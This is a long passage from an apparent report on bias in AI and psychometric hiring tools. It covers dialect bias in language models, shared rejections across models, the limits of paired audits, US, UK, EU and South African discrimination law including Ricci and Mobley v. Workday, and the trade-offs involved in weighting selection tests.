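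A mistake in one of the study's own checks shows why the pairing matters. Rewording the instructions seemed to create a penalty of 0.32 points for Black names, but the sampling had given those names weaker applications. Under the original wording, their applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. Comparing the same applications reduced the effect to 0.01 points.

### Dialect as a cue

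Applicants can also reveal their background through how they write. In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues compared models' responses to African American English and standard American English. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models described African Americans fairly positively when the prompt named the group, but judged speakers negatively when only the dialect suggested their race. The difference was largest in models post-trained on human feedback, such as GPT-4. The models also suggested less prestigious jobs for people who used the dialect.

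Newer language models also show racial bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models, and all of them rated texts in African American English lower on hireability. The average difference was 0.305 and was significant for 14 models. The differences for professional tone (0.774) and for how educated the writer seemed (0.688) were larger and significant for every model. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models were biased against tweets in the dialect both when judging them alone and when comparing them with standard English.

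The bias extends beyond American speech. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that ten models associated both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative descriptions of people looking for housing. The models sometimes associated Standard Nigerian English, which has more prestige in Nigeria, with more positive descriptions, so nationality alone doesn't explain the bias.

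Post-training may have changed how models treat names without changing how they treat dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites evidence that reward models, which rate a language model's answers during post-training, often score mainstream English higher than African American English. Filters also remove much of the dialect from the training text.

An audit that changes only names would not detect dialect bias. How much this bias matters in hiring depends on the tool. Most applicants write their résumés in standard English, so tweets are a poor proxy for them. Dialect is more likely to appear in a chat with a recruiting bot, an open-ended answer typed on a phone, or the transcript of a video interview.

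### When most models reject the same person

The repeated rejections in the pymetrics data came from one vendor, but models from different companies can also reject the same people. Bone and colleagues measured how often this happens with ten models, in base and post-trained versions. Each model chose between two applicants for a vacancy, 20 times for each version of the application. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

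The base models unanimously rejected 5.6% of applicants, and the post-trained models 17.3%. If each model rejected half the applicants independently, they would all reject about 1%. Most of the increase after post-training came from closer agreement about skills, job titles and degrees. Leaving demographic effects aside, the average correlation between two models' choices rose by 0.377, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by 0.092.

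The post-trained models had exclusion rates of 12.2% to 21.7% across eight groups defined by race, sex and age. Age accounted for most of that range, with average rates of 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Race made little difference, which fits the small gaps the same models showed between applicants with different names.

These figures probably overstate how often a real applicant would be shut out, because all ten models compared the applicant with the same rival for the same job. Someone who applies to ten employers faces different rivals and vacancies. Still, a bias that many models share would affect the same applicants at many employers. This could happen with dialect, since all 19 models in the hireability test leaned in the same direction.

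### What a paired audit leaves out

A paired audit can find no bias in a tool that has a severe adverse impact. It measures how a model treats the same résumé under two names, but real applicants from different groups don't submit the same résumés. The gap in their pass rates has two parts:

total gap = effect of the cue + effect of differences between the résumés

Suppose 60% of a retailer's white applicants and 45% of its Black applicants pass a language-model screen. The retailer then puts white names on the Black applicants' résumés and runs them again, and 44% pass. The effect of the names is 44 − 45, or −1 point, a slight advantage for Black names. The effect of the résumés is 60 − 44, or 16 points. A paired audit would measure only the effect of the names, even though the screen's impact ratio is 45/60, or 0.75.

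The 16 points could come from experience that matters in the job, or from the model giving higher scores for unpaid internships, well-known universities, unbroken employment or polished English. Some groups have had less chance to gain these advantages, which may not make anyone better at selling. Changing the name on a résumé does not remove them.

Measuring the total gap requires pass rates by group for real applicants, which mandated bias audits can supply. Judging whether the part of the gap that comes from résumés is justified also requires job performance data, to check the scores for validity and differential prediction. The 2026 hiring audits used fictitious candidates or altered public résumés, so they have no pass rates for real applicants and no performance data.

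## Legal duties, and limits on correcting disparities

American law makes employers liable for adverse impact they can't justify, but it also forbids the simplest ways of removing that impact. An employer that finds a gap between groups can be sued by one group if it keeps the test and by another if it changes the scores. Federal agencies stopped bringing adverse impact cases in 2025, but rejected applicants can still sue because Congress has not changed the statute.

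### The Civil Rights Act of 1991

The present burdens of proof grew out of *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), a dispute at an Alaskan salmon cannery. The workers showed that most cannery jobs went to non-white people and most other jobs to white people. The Supreme Court ruled that they also had to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. It also ruled that the employer only had to produce evidence of a business reason, and that the workers then had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress reversed the second ruling in 1991 and left the first in place, according to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

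The change matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose the invented retailer's only study of its test covers 60 sales staff, too few to show whether scores predict sales. The applicants would lose under *Wards Cove*, because they couldn't prove that the test was unrelated to the job. The 1991 Act instead requires the retailer to prove that the test is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", so the retailer would lose unless it had other evidence. The Act does not define "job related" or "business necessity".

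Applicants don't always have to isolate one practice. If they show that the parts of a selection process can't be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as a single practice. An employer that can't explain how a model combines an applicant's game results, answers and work history may therefore have to defend the overall score.

The 1991 Act also made it illegal to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It has no exception for employers trying to reduce adverse impact. Before the ban, many state employment offices used a federal aptitude test and reported each applicant's percentile within the applicant's own racial group. An average Black applicant and an average white applicant would both appear at the 50th percentile, although their raw scores differed.

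At the retailer's pass mark of about 47.5, 60% of white and 45% of Black applicants pass. Lowering the mark to 43.7 for Black applicants alone would equalise the pass rates but would be illegal. If the retailer lowered it to 43.7 for everyone, about 74% of white and 60% of Black applicants would pass, and the impact ratio would be 0.81. The retailer would have about 830 more people to interview, all of whom scored below the current mark.

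Someone who proves intentional discrimination can recover compensatory and punitive damages on top of back pay, but someone who proves only disparate impact can't. An employer that illegally adjusts scores may therefore owe more per person than one that leaves an unjustified gap alone.

### Ricci v. DeStefano

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters written and oral exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the lieutenant's exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The impact ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. Under the city's rules, everyone eligible for the eight lieutenant vacancies was white. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit and threw out the exam results for both ranks. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter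 then sued for disparate treatment.

The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters in 2009, five to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the city had rejected the results because of race, which it could justify only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The low ratios were not enough, because the city would be liable only if the exams weren't job-related or if it had refused an equally good alternative with less impact. The firm that designed the exams had interviewed and observed firefighters to learn what the jobs involved.

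One proposed alternative was to weight the written exam at 30% and the oral exam at 70%, instead of 60% and 40%, which would have brought three Black candidates into consideration. Kennedy wrote that reweighting the exams after seeing the results could well have broken the 1991 ban on altering scores. But he also wrote that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An employer that pilots two questionnaires and picks the one with the smaller gap is therefore in a much stronger legal position than one that waits for real applicants' results and then changes the scoring.

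This distinction is hard to apply to machine-learning models. A model that takes race as an input when it scores people can give two applicants different scores for identical answers, which looks like what Congress banned. If developers use race only during training, to choose a model with a smaller gap between groups, identical answers get identical scores. That resembles designing a test in advance, but the developers still chose the scoring key partly for its racial results. The courts have not settled whether the ban covers this.

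### The EEOC's cases against assessments

The EEOC's best-known cases over corporate hiring assessments ended in agreements, so no judge ruled on the tests. In 2015 Target agreed to pay $2.8 million. The EEOC had found that three assessments Target formerly used for professional jobs disproportionately screened out applicants by race and sex, and were not sufficiently job-related. It also found that one of them, which psychologists carried out, amounted to a medical examination that disability law forbids before a job offer. Target admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed to study whether its assessments predicted performance and to monitor them for adverse impact.

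The EEOC reached a similar agreement with the pharmacy chain CVS in 2018, the same year as its agreement with Best Buy. It had found reasonable cause to believe that CVS's personality tests also had an adverse impact by race and national origin. Like Best Buy, CVS admitted no liability. Reasonable cause means that the agency thinks a violation is more likely than not. This is a weaker finding than a judgment after trial, where the companies could have presented their own evidence that the tests predicted performance.

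### The federal reversal

New cases of this kind are unlikely under the present administration. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC then stopped pursuing such claims, according to National Law Review. On June 4, 2026, the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that prioritizes intentional discrimination.

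Five days later the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide federal agencies, told the EEOC that the Uniform Guidelines were unconstitutional. The office argues that the government may not discriminate by race or push others to do so. Because nearly every hiring practice disadvantages some group, it says, employers who are liable for disparities alone will track their numbers by race and adjust their decisions to avoid disparities. It therefore reads the statute narrowly, as a way to "smoke out" practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

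On this reading, an employer only has to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Applicants must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, not outside factors or the employer's other practices. They must also prove that an alternative would have less adverse impact and work just as well, including on cost. The office objects in particular to the Guidelines' validation requirements, which list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that correlates test scores with performance.

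The office treats aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements as presumptively job-related, although the Supreme Court struck down both kinds of requirement in *Griggs*. To reconcile its position with *Griggs*, the office suggests there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, but the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination.

On July 1, former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, regardless of motive. They object that the office relies heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 ruling about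 drawing congressional districts by race. They also say that the office gives no evidence that the law pressures employers into making decisions based on race. They warn that the opinion seems designed to let employers use untested screening tools, including AI, without checking that they are relevant to the job.

The former leaders have the stronger argument about the statute's words. Congress required employers to *demonstrate* that a practice is job-related, and presuming that it is removes most of that burden. The office can point to New Haven as a real example of the incentive to make racial decisions, but the Court responded by requiring a strong basis in evidence for such decisions, without weakening the rule against disparate impact. The constitutional question is open, since the Court expressly left it undecided in *Ricci*. Employers who are sued can now raise the office's arguments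 themselves, and the Supreme Court might agree with them, since it accepted similar reasoning in *Callais*.

The opinion could also limit lawful remedies. The Office of Legal Counsel states that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. Under a broad reading, an employer would risk liability for choosing one valid test over another because the chosen test has a smaller gap between groups. That reading is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's statement about designing tests and with the statute, which makes an employer liable for refusing an equally good alternative with less impact.

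### What the agencies have changed

The EEOC has rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. As of July 6, 2026, employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). On July 31, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, issued an interim rule that removes the Uniform Guidelines from its own regulations. Federal agencies must still use hiring practices that are job-related, professionally developed and based on a job analysis.

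The EEOC's rescission of the Uniform Guidelines is further behind. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists the final rule as planned for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. By October, the EEOC had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule had been reported by early December, so the EEOC's Guidelines formally remain in force. The EEOC says its rescission would not affect how other agencies apply them.

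Employers may lose as much as they gain from this. The Guidelines gave them an accepted method for proving that a test was job-related, and the statute will still require that proof if an applicant sues. Judges may still find the Guidelines' principles persuasive, and an employer that had stopped validating its tests would then have little evidence that they were job-related.

Another proposal would end the Guidelines' requirement to keep validation documents and the data needed to compare selection rates by race, sex and ethnicity. A second would end a 60-year-old requirement for larger employers to report the race and sex of their workforces each year. The EEOC voted 2 to 1 for this second proposal in July, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). The annual reports cover employees, not applicants, so they can't be used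 to calculate a test's impact ratio. Losing the selection records would therefore make adverse impact much harder to detect than losing the annual reports would.

None of this amends Title VII or binds the courts, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate impact cases. But a rejected applicant usually knows only her own result. When the EEOC investigates a charge, it can demand the employer's records on everyone who applied, while a private plaintiff normally can't demand them until a lawsuit is under way.

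### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in San Francisco, shows that private plaintiffs can challenge AI hiring tools in court, but that progress is slow. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company in February 2023. He alleges that employers using its AI tools rejected all of his more than 100 job applications. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1230 Columbus, 2026) reports that some of the plaintiffs' rejections allegedly came within hours. The plaintiffs also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, could have indicated his race.

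The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its tools on information about employers' existing workforces and that the tools may therefore reproduce past bias. Workday disputes this and denies wrongdoing. It says its tools assess qualifications and its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

Workday was not the employer for the jobs at those other companies, so the plaintiffs had to explain why Title VII covers it. The statute also covers employers' agents, and in July 2024 the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday may be one, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Judge Rita Lin rejected the claims that Workday intended to discriminate. On agency, she ruled only that the allegations, if true, could make a vendor liable.

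Later rulings have allowed some claims and dismissed others. In March 2026, Lin allowed disparate impact claims to proceed (Mealey's, *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt*, 2026). On June 22, she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds but left the claims about Black applicants in place (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). She also dismissed a claim that Workday was liable as an employer for using the same procedures in its own hiring, according to HR Dive.

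In the same order, Lin held that California's discrimination law could cover applicants in other states who sought jobs outside California, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. If that ruling stands, a vendor's location could allow applicants across the country to sue under state law too, whatever happens to federal law.

In May, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data, because the company's lawyers had curated the data and used the results, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The ruling gives companies a reason to test for bias through their lawyers, since doing so makes testing less risky. But applicants and the public may never see the results, even when a company advertises that it tests its products.

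On September 14 the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of classes defined by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request in a November 10 filing, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that the classes would cover millions of applicants to hundreds of employers, and that three different features are at issue. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built the features on different data, and each customer chooses whether and how to use them.

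This is a serious obstacle, because a class action requires questions that have the same answer for most of its members. An impact ratio can differ widely between jobs, as it did for pymetrics. Pooling jobs with different settings can also hide or reverse a gap.

Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs' written statements describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. But most applications fail at any employer. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that the company's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. A feature could considerably lower Black applicants' chances without making their rejections look any different. A comparison of pass rates by race, with the feature on and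 off, would be much better evidence.

The age claims fall under a different statute and are at a different stage. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday wants her to break up the collective, arguing that for the overwhelming majority of members, there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. That ruling does not decide anything about race, and the Office of Legal Counsel left age claims out of its opinion. The hearing on the classes and the age collective is on March 9, 2027.

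### The complaints about Aon

The dispute over the consultancy Aon is closer to ordinary personality testing. In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, about three Aon products: a personality questionnaire, an AI-scored video interview and a game-like reasoning test. The ACLU alleged that Aon falsely marketed its assessments as free of bias. It said the personality questions closely tracked traits associated with autism and other mental-health conditions, and the reasoning test showed racial disparities. Aon replied that its assessments follow legal and professional guidelines and that clients use them alongside other checks.

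*Jones v. MarketStar and Aon*, filed in December 2025, takes a dispute over Aon's assessments to court. It names both the vendor and the hiring company, so it could raise the same question of vendor liability as Mobley's case. An advertising complaint, unlike either lawsuit, depends on whether the seller's claims are true. A claim that a test has no bias could be deceptive even if the test is job-related and lawful to use.

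### State laws

Some states are adding duties while the federal government withdraws. California's regulations on automated hiring systems took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's ban on disparate impact to these systems, require employers to keep the related data for four years, and let courts consider whether an employer tested for bias. They also state that a system measuring reaction time, facial expression or tone of voice may disadvantage people because of their race, national origin or disability.

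An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers from using AI in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating, and from using ZIP codes as a stand-in for a protected group. Employers must also tell applicants when they use AI. Under an older Illinois law, an employer that relies only on AI analysis of a video to choose whom to interview in person must report the race and ethnicity of those who do and don't advance. Texas's AI law, also in force since January 2026, instead prohibits systems developed or used with intent to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone isn't enough to prove that intent.

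### Britain, the European Union and South Africa

The Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, forbids employers from using a practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage unless they show that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. It sets no numerical threshold such as the four-fifths rule. To judge proportionality, a tribunal must weigh the harm to the group against the benefit to the employer, so a test that predicts performance only weakly may be hard to justify if the gap between groups is large.

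*Essop v Home Office* (2017) concerned a test that British civil servants had to pass to be promoted. Ethnic minority candidates passed at 40% of the white rate, and nobody knew why. The Home Office argued that the claimants had to explain the gap, but the Supreme Court ruled that they only had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves. This ruling is much more favourable to claimants than the Office of Legal Counsel's causation standard, under which an employer might blame a gap on outside factors such as schooling.

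British law also limits how employers can correct disparities. An employer may prefer a candidate from an under-represented group only if the candidate is as well qualified as the rival, and it can't do so as a general policy. Cheshire Police lost a case in 2019 after treating all 127 candidates who had passed its interview as equally good and then giving preference to minority candidates. Passing the interview showed only that a candidate was good enough, and some who passed could still be better than others.

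The EU's Racial Equality Directive uses a test similar to Britain's. It covers practices that *would* put an ethnic group at a disadvantage, and claimants can use evidence other than statistics. This helps claimants in countries such as France, where employers mostly can't record ethnicity and so nobody can calculate an impact ratio.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their makers must examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. They may also process data on ethnicity, under strict conditions, if they need it to detect and correct bias. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. A separate ban on inferring people's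 emotions at work has applied since February 2025. The Commission's guidance extends it to recruitment, so an automated video interview in the EU can't score an applicant's apparent enthusiasm from her face or voice.

South Africa's Employment Equity Act prohibits psychological testing of employees and job applicants unless the test has been scientifically shown to be valid and reliable, can be applied fairly to everyone, and is not biased against any employee or group. Applicants therefore don't have to show unequal pass rates to challenge a test. The Act could prohibit a biased questionnaire with equal pass rates, such as the one that underrates modest applicants. The American Guidelines would not require the employer to validate that questionnaire, because they require validation only after an adverse impact appears.

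## Reducing disparities by choosing and combining tests

American employers can't adjust scores by race, but they can choose which tests to give, how to weight them and where to set the pass mark. These choices often involve a trade-off between validity and diversity, because some tests that predict performance well also show large score gaps between groups. Cognitive ability tests were long the standard example. Psychologists believed they were among the best predictors of performance, so an employer that dropped them to reduce adverse impact would expect to hire noticeably worse workers. Research since 2022 suggests that the loss in performance is much smaller than previously believed.

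### Lower estimates of validity

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review estimated the validity of ability tests at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered this estimate to 0.31 in a 2022 recalculation, which they explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023).

The change comes from a correction for range restriction. Scores usually vary less among the people an employer hired than among all applicants, which lowers their correlation with performance. If r is the correlation among employees and applicants' scores have U times the standard deviation of employees' scores, the simplest correction is

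corrected r = rU ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

With r at 0.30 and U at 1.5, the corrected figure is 0.43. With U at 1.05, it is only 0.31.

Earlier reviews took large values of U from studies that tested applicants and measured their performance later, then applied those values to every study. But about 80% of the studies had tested current employees, whom the employer had almost always hired on some other basis. Sackett and colleagues calculated that range restriction in such samples is usually small, so the old correction was far too large.

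The table shows some of the results. The low end is the validity that a test should exceed in about nine settings out of ten, and a positive d means that white people scored higher on average than Black people. All the validities include a correction for unreliable performance ratings, which typically raises a raw correlation by about 30%. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomes the lower figures but doubts that corrected validities should be used for selection at all.

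| Test | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Low end | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Biodata, scored by what predicted performance | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Integrity | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Situational judgment: what is the best response? | – | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
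| Situational judgment: what would you do? | – | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Conscientiousness, general questions | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.32 |

Integrity tests ask about honesty and rule-breaking, and situational judgment tests ask how to handle problems at work. On these figures, a structured interview predicts performance better than an ability test and has less than a third of the gap in scores between groups. A review of 113 studies from this century, which Sackett and colleagues cite, found an even lower predictive validity for ability tests, 0.23.

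### Dropping the ability test

Sackett and colleagues also calculated the best weights for a combination of six tests: ability, biodata, conscientiousness, structured interview, integrity and situational judgment. Leaving out the ability test lowered the validity of the combined score from 0.66 to 0.46 with the old validities, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the new ones. Among combinations with the same number of tests, those with and without an ability test had almost the same average validity.

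Berry, Lievens and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, conclude from the same six tests that excluding ability tests generally reduces validity little or not at all and substantially reduces adverse impact. Reaching an impact ratio of 0.80 still requires giving up some validity. The remaining gaps come from tests such as biodata and interviews.

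Conscientiousness questionnaires contribute less to this solution than you would expect from their tiny gap. Among the six tests, conscientiousness gets a weight of −0.04, compared with 0.28 for integrity and 0.39 for the structured interview. It predicts performance on its own, but the other tests already capture most of what it predicts, so it would be more useful to an employer that doesn't use them.

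### The critics

Oh, Le and Roth objected that range restriction can matter even in studies of current employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but mainly where the employer had selected people using a measure that correlated above 0.70 with the test and had hired no more than a tenth of applicants. They consider it implausible that the average study met both conditions.

Kulikowski (2023) argues in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* that people end up in jobs that match their ability, so employees in one job vary less in ability than the general population, even without testing. Much of this sorting happens before people apply, so applicants for one job also vary less than the population. Other critics put that reduction at only about 10%, which would leave a good deal of range restriction to correct. The true validity of ability tests may therefore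 be somewhat higher than 0.31.

Kulikowski also points out that the new estimate doesn't allow for job complexity, although ability predicts performance better in complex jobs. His practical objections are stronger. A small firm can buy a standardised ability test, but it would have to develop a good structured interview and train people to conduct it, and interviewers have more room for prejudice. Sackett and colleagues accept that ability tests remain useful where employers need something quickly or where training new staff is very expensive. They also stress that the validity of structured interviews varies widely, from about 0.18 to 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings, so an employer that writes a careless interview can't count on 0.42.

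### Choosing the weights

Suppose an employer has two uncorrelated tests. Test A has a validity of 0.40 and a d of 0.80, and test B has a validity of 0.30 and a d of 0.10. The formula for the d of a weighted total also gives its validity when each test's d is replaced by its validity. Weights of 4 for A and 3 for B give a validity of (4 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.30) ÷ √(4² + 3²), or 0.50, the highest that any weighting of these two tests can reach.

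| Weight on A : weight on B | Validity | d | Impact ratio, half of reference group passes | Impact ratio, a tenth passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 4 : 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.495 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 1 : 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 1 : 5 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| B only | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Replacing the most valid weights with equal weights lowers validity by 1% and does little to reduce the disparity. Weights of 1 to 2 lower validity by about 11% and, if half the reference group passes, raise the impact ratio from 0.48 to 0.65. Reaching a ratio of 0.80 requires giving up about a quarter of the validity.

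A weighting is Pareto-optimal if no other weighting does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. Every row meets this condition except the first, which uses test A alone. Weights of 7 to 24 have the same validity of 0.40 but a lower d of 0.32.

With more tests, trial and error is a poor way to find such weights. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007), in *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact*, offer a systematic method:

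1. Estimate each test's validity and gap and the correlations between the tests, from the employer's own study or published research. Also estimate the mix of applicants and the share that the employer will hire.
2. Assume that scores and performance follow normal distributions with the same spread in each group. Formulas then give the expected performance of those hired, and the impact ratio, for any set of weights.
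3. Find the weights that maximise performance and the weights that maximise the impact ratio. These are the two ends of the curve.
4. Have a computer find optimal weights at evenly spaced points between the ends. The employer can rule out negative weights, which would count a desirable trait against an applicant.
5. Choose a point on the curve. The method can't make this choice, because it depends on how much performance the employer will give up.

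The example has four tests, an applicant pool that is a quarter Black, and jobs for 15% of applicants. Performance is given in standard deviations above the average applicant's.

| Point on the curve | Impact ratio | Expected performance | Ability | Structured interview | Conscientiousness | Biodata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performance | 0.30 | 0.78 | 28% | 34% | 12% | 26% |
| 5% less performance | 0.48 | 0.74 | 9% | 45% | 15% | 31% |
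| No weight on ability | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% | 51% | 20% | 29% |
| Four-fifths rule met | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0% | 21% | 79% | 0% |
| Highest impact ratio | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With 1,000 applicants for 150 jobs, accepting 5% less performance would raise the number of Black people hired from about 14 to 21. Meeting the four-fifths rule would raise it to about 32 but would lose 40% of the performance gain. The weights need to be chosen carefully, because among those that give an impact ratio of 0.48, expected performance ranges from 0.52 to 0.74.

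In *Some comments on pareto thinking, test validity, and adverse impact*, Potosky, Bobko and Roth object that the method asks employers to give up validity in the hope of reducing adverse impact. In *Pareto-optimal predictor composite formation*, Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2008) answer that the trade-off arises because the two goals are different, not because they are opposites. Choosing the most valid weights is also a value judgement, since it gives adverse impact no importance.

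Olenick and Somaraju, in *On the undervaluing of diversity in the validity–diversity tradeoff consideration*, criticise the method for counting each person's own performance but not the possible benefit of a diverse team. They expect this benefit to be greatest in complex work where people depend on each other, but acknowledge that research on these effects is complicated. An employer would need to estimate the benefit for its own teams before adding it to the calculation.

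### Why the gains shrink

The calculated weights work best for the sample used to estimate them, and some of the differences in any sample are due to chance. In a study of 150 white and 50 Black workers, an estimate of d has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.32. Suppose two tests both have a true gap of 0.30, but their estimates in that sample are 0.14 and 0.46. If half the reference group passes, an employer that uses only the first test would expect an impact ratio of 0.89, but the ratio among new applicants would average about 0.76.

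*Diversity shrinkage* (Song, Wee and Newman, 2017) measured this effect in simulations. The gain in diversity shrank considerably in samples of 500 or fewer when the weights combined ability tests with other kinds of test, but it typically shrank very little in samples of 100 or more when they combined only ability tests. The gain shrank most where it had been largest in the original sample. Even so, with at least 100 people, the calculated weights usually did better than equal weights.

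Published estimates based on many studies are less affected by chance, but they may not fit the employer's jobs. De Corte and colleagues tested this risk by raising or lowering each estimate by up to half its value. Their weights still did better than inferior weights on both goals in 61% to 70% of comparisons, and worse on both in at most 3%.

### Changing what the tests measure

Employers can also measure narrower traits that matter in the job and ask how people behave at work instead of in general. Asking about behavior at work raises validity from 0.09 to 0.23 for emotional stability and from 0.11 to 0.21 for extraversion, according to Sackett and colleagues. If a personality test predicts better, an employer can put less weight on tests with large gaps. Leaving out irrelevant facets also removes any gaps they had. However, some facets have larger gaps than the broad trait, as even-temperedness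 does between white and Asian people, so an employer has to check the facets it keeps.

Rewriting or dropping items with differential item functioning (DIF) removes group differences that don't reflect the trait. Dropping two faulty items from a ten-item scale could remove a spurious d of 0.20, as in the earlier example. If the scale's reliability was 0.70, shortening it would lower reliability to about 0.65 and validity by about 4%. In practice the benefit is often smaller, because some items with DIF favor one group and some favor the other. The review *Strategies for dealing with the diversity-validity dilemma in personnel selection* (De Soete, Lievens and Druart, 2013) concludes that removing such items seems to have a limited effect on diversity and an uncertain effect on validity.

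Asking people from different groups to think aloud as they answer can show how to reword an item, but De Soete and colleagues found no good evidence yet that this narrows gaps in hiring tests. They report better results from a scoring change by McDaniel and colleagues, who adjusted scores on a situational judgment test for each person's general tendency to give high or extreme ratings. This substantially reduced the Black–white gap and raised validity. The same correction is riskier for a personality questionnaire, because someone who gives high ratings throughout may really have more of every desirable trait.

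A forced-choice questionnaire makes applicants choose between statements that seem equally attractive, such as "I finish what I start" and "I stay calm under pressure". They can't agree strongly with both, so a habit of agreeing or choosing extreme answers doesn't affect their scores, and exaggerating is harder. This should narrow gaps caused by one group exaggerating more, but there is no reliable estimate of how much it changes ethnic gaps in hiring.

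The format also creates a scoring problem. If each of 30 choices gives one point to one of three traits, everyone's points add up to 30, so someone high on all three traits can get the same scores as someone low on all three. Statistical models that estimate each trait separately reduce this problem but make the scores harder to explain. Statements that are equally attractive in one culture may not be in another, which could bring back the bias the format was meant to remove.

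### Simulations and structured interviews

Simulations have applicants do tasks that resemble the job, and can predict performance with less reliance on abstract reasoning. De Soete and colleagues report Black–white gaps of about 0.52 for assessment centres (a series of job-like exercises), 0.52 to 0.73 for work samples, and 0.24 to 0.38 for situational judgment tests. Technical exercises have the largest gaps, so replacing an ability test with one may do little to reduce disparities.

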